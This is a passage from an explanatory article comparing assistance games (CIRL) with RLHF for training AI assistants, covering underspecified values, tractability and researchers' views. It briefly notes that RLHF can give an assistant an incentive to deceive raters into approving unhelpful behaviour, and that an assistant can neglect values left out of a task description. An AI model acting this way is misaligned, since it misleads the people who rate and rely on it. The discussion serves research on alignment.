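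But words still leave a utility function largely unspecified. M R and colleagues point out that a complete description of a picture might have to be as long as the picture's data. People omit most details as unimportant, but they sometimes omit important ones too.

Even a clear statement of values can leave trade-offs undecided. Suppose someone tells a robot that her vase matters more to her than speed. A shortcut would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of breaking the vase. The robot should take the shortcut if she would rather lose the vase than 500 minutes, but it can't tell that from her statement. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant uses a language model to score each possible action against a written intent. When the text doesn't cover a trade-off, the score depends on what the model learned in training about people in general, which may not fit this user.

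### Too hard, or only just tractable?

Most assistants learn from people through a simpler method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which no human acts alongside the assistant towards a shared goal. People compare a model's responses, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Further training then makes the assistant produce responses that the second model scores highly.

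Looking back in 2026, Lawrence Chan, who worked on the assistive bandit, noted that the method that had become standard was a much cruder form of preference learning than CIRL proposed, and that it does not explicitly account for people's uncertainty about their own preferences. He judged that assistance games were too hard to apply directly to large models and complicated settings, and not very fruitful as theory. He added that researchers had largely abandoned the formal study of reward learning.

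Supporters such as Lazarski and Fisac concede that solving assistance games in general is still too demanding for a robot to do while it acts, even with the improved method of Malik and colleagues. They therefore restrict themselves to games that one action can settle.

Laidlaw and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from their results, that assistance games are a tractable way to train assistants in complex environments. They also argue that RLHF has faults that an assistance game would avoid. People can be fooled into approving unhelpful behaviour, which gives the assistant an incentive to deceive them, and training it to produce highly rated single replies discourages it from asking questions.

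One proposal would replace RLHF with a game in which messages are the actions and θ is a written description of a task. One language model would play the human, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. Deceiving the simulated human would not help the assistant, because the judge would know the real goal. This protection covers only what the description includes, so the assistant gains nothing by respecting anything else people care about.

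The training method of M R and colleagues already has much the same structure, with a hidden description, a simulated user who knows it, and a judge. This method and the work of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues weaken Chan's claim that such games are too hard to apply to language models, at least for single tasks. They do less to weaken his doubts about the original theory, because all these systems fix a model of the human in advance, and none computes an optimal pair of policies or needs a human who plans how to teach. Chan's verdict still fits the game in which both players plan, though a more hopeful one fits a reduced version in which only the robot does.

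Neither side can yet cite a direct, full-scale comparison. This would require training two large assistants from the same starting model, one with RLHF and one in an assistance game, and having people use both for tasks whose goals they had to work out themselves.
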